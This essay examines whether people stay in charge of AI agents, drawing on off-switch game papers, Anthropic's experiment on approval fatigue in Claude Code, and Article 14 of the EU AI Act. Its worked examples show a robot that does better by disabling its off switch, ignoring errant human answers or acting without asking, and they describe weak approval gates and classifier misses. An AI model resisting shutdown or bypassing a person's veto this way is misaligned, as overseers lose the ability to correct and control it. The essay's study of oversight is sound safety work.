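A manager who only answers an assistant's questions decides the cases the assistant refers, and the assistant decides the rest. The main argument that such a manager is still in charge comes from a simple game about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

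The robot has one possible action. It can take the action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, where doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

A robot that decides alone will act if the average value, E[U], is above 0 and otherwise do nothing, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from waiting is therefore

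gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The average is 6 − 8 = −2, so a robot that decides alone does best by doing nothing, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, a gain of 6 over deciding alone. This gain is again the expected value of information, which here comes from the person's decision. Leaving the switch alone serves the robot's own aim, so it needs no separate rule requiring it to obey.

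The gain disappears when the robot is certain. If U is definitely +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. The gain also shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the person answers wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e, which is less than doing nothing once e is above about 43 percent. A more confident robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes, as the table shows for an action worth +10 if good and −20 if bad.

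| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain if the person never errs | Errs 5% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

When the gain is negative, the robot expects to serve the person better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have. It also lets the person's error rate differ between good and bad proposals, which matters for people who approve nearly everything.

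Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot unsure about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The argument therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated, but many current models are overconfident.

### Replies to the game

The robot uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values can leave the robot with no reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that researchers should look for systems whose obedience depends on less of the system being correct, for example only one small module that engineers have checked.

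Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a few misleading answers are enough to make asking a person worse than not asking. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers always reflect what she wants, because Rob then avoids the one case in ten in which she would dislike the hotel. If more than about 1.2 percent of her answers are misleading, booking without asking is worth more. Neth thinks misleading answers are common, since people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

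Neth also separates listening from obeying. Rob may want to hear Alice's answer and still book the hotel after she says no. So a record that an agent consulted someone doesn't show that the person had any power over the decision.

One response is that a robot should overrule people who are making a mistake. Neth agrees that this can look reasonable, but only if the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable, and people want an off switch largely for cases where those beliefs aren't. The game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences exactly. If Neth is right, they have to specify the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences instead, which is probably just as hard.

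Even a person who never makes mistakes may not get to decide everything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

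| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old version, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on the new one, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. That plan has an expected value of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant then acts without permission half the time, even though it wants exactly what the person wants.

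The assistant could do better still by telling the person which code it has. The person would then approve only the two combinations that work, for an expected value of 2. So what the assistant includes in its question matters as much as whether it asks. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing only limited communication, or giving the person more information, sometimes makes the assistant defer less under the best plan.

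The game also assumes that asking a question doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the game's main conclusions depend on this assumption. If asking reduces the payoff by 5, the gain of 6 in the first example falls to 1, and the gain of 1 for the robot that is 95 percent confident becomes a loss of 4.

Finally, the person has to be the only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as one of the conditions for the result. An assistant that can read old e-mails has such a source. Looking things up and observing behaviour save people time, but also weaken this reason for an agent to preserve a person's veto.

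Some researchers look for a reason for an AI to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on the AI being unsure. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes one such approach, from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), as "lexicographic", which means that goals are ranked and a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are tied. If accepting shutdown ranks above finishing the task, no amount of success at the task can justify resisting shutdown.

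### The agent chooses the moment, the question and the options

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. Someone who answers an agent's questions at work usually knows less and sees only part of what the agent does.

The agent asks only when it is unsure, so it never consults the person about the errors it makes confidently. The off-switch game has the same weakness, because a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision.

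The agent also writes the question. Offering a short list of answers saves the person effort but gives the agent more influence over the choice. If it asks, "Should the report go to Patel or Lindgren?", the manager may pick one without considering whether the figures are ready to send. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

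The person may not know enough to challenge what the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an overseer must track the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions from long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. They cite a study of experienced programmers who took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

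With an approval gate, the agent doesn't decide when to ask a person, but the gate protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99 percent.

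In a more informative experiment from the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

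Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

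The experiment shows why Wängberg and colleagues' separate error rates matter. Suppose the person in the first off-switch example approves 97 percent of good actions and, like the testers, 86.4 percent of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20, or about −1.1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. The example is extreme, since most people would probably become more careful if four in ten proposals were bad. Still, a reviewer who approves almost everything adds very little protection, even if they rarely block a good action.

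Many users respond to constant permission requests by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without one, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Users treat plans differently from individual commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they pay attention when a question covers the whole approach rather than one command among hundreds. It doesn't prove that they are good at spotting danger in plans, since they may reject a plan because they wanted something else. A company with little reviewing time should probably use it on plans and on actions that are hard to undo.

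Auto mode moves the decision about when to ask a person from one piece of software to another. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed in the experiment would have run without anyone being asked to approve them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

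### People who are rarely called lose practice

Fewer requests mean less fatigue, but they can also leave people out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, yet the operator is then needed mostly for rare and difficult cases. A manager who hasn't chosen a recipient for a year may no longer know what Lindgren is allowed to see.

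Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that link heavy use of AI and other automation with weaker critical thinking, lost skills and less vigilance. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. Some of this evidence is indirect. Brain activity during essay writing doesn't show that the writer will later be worse at checking an agent, and several accounts of fading attention are programmers' descriptions of their own experience. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline within one session, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill either.

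Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed a complete one. A tired person approves plans quickly, and the developer counts the approvals as successes. Training then favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make careful review less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Losing a skill matters when a system still makes mistakes that only a practised person would catch. Few people suffer from being slow at long division, because calculators hardly ever make mistakes.

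Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired reviewers.

### Authority and the word "tool"

Tang and colleagues argue that calling a person a "tool" does not reduce that person's authority. In their view, people remain "the ultimate locus of value" because designers still judge the system by whether its users find it useful and satisfying. They also argue that a person who makes fewer but more important decisions may shape the result more than one who supervises constantly.

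A system can serve a person's interests without being under that person's control. A self-driving car can make a trip for a toddler's benefit, for example, but the toddler has no say in it. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants described a similar loss of control when they reported feeling "carried along", even though the system gave them better results on average.

The Human Tool design gives users one real power, because the decisions they reserve in their profiles stay theirs however confident the model is. But this power is weakened because the model decides whether a step counts as one of those decisions. If Alice has reserved "major decisions" for herself, the model decides whether a change of hotel is major.

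Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, recommend that designers specify whether the relationship between people and agents is supervision, delegation, cooperation or coordination. Under that scheme, calling a person as a tool is coordination, and a company that also wants supervision has to arrange it separately. They also argue that human involvement makes it clearer who is accountable. But holding a person accountable can be unfair if they saw only the agent's questions. For example, the manager might take the blame for a report that went to Lindgren, even though the assistant never asked about it.

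### What would keep the person in charge

An employee also chooses when to consult the boss, but the boss is still in charge because they can forbid things in advance, inspect the work without being asked and stop it at any time. A person who answers an agent's questions needs similar powers to be in charge.

Approval gates let a person choose in advance which decisions will need their approval. There should be few gates, to avoid tiring the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups, and monitor the others or review the overall results.

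The design of the gate also matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The assistant could ask the manager to type the recipient's full name instead of clicking "Approve". If the manager types "Patel" and the draft is addressed to Lindgren, the software can detect the mismatch even if the manager never looks at the draft.

The person also needs a right to interrupt that the agent can't delay or block. But people have to notice a problem before they can interrupt, and a manager who hears from the agent only when it has a question may not notice one.

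Regular reports of what the agent decided without asking would help with this. An entry might read, "Sent to Patel, like the last six reports. Lindgren was the other match." The manager could read it in a few seconds and might still correct the mistake. Ordinary software should compile these reports from the log of actions, because an agent's own summary may leave things out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw logs.

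A complete list of the agent's actions would soon become as tiring as constant permission requests. Showing every action that is hard to undo and a random sample of the rest would be more practical. If people check the sample carefully, the company also gets an estimate of how often the agent is confidently wrong.

Companies can test the reviewers as well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend regular practice without AI, and separating the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Their paper collects these measures but doesn't test them on agents, so it can't show which are worthwhile.

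### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these powers for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An assistant that e-mails reports probably isn't one, but a system that screens job applicants is. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

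- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

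A system that calls on a person only when its confidence is low would probably not satisfy the article. Suppose software rejects job applicants by itself when it is at least 80 percent confident and sends the others to a recruiter. A recruiter who never sees the confident rejections can't monitor them for anomalies or override one "in any particular situation".

But the article doesn't ban confidence thresholds. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk and the system's autonomy. The company could keep its threshold if the recruiter could also see every rejection, reverse any of them and stop the software. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however confident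 the system is. There may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Effective oversight is harder to define. Article 14 requires a system to enable people to notice and correct errors, but it sets no minimum for how many they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how compliance could be checked. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and its overseers might still do no better than the testers who approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands.
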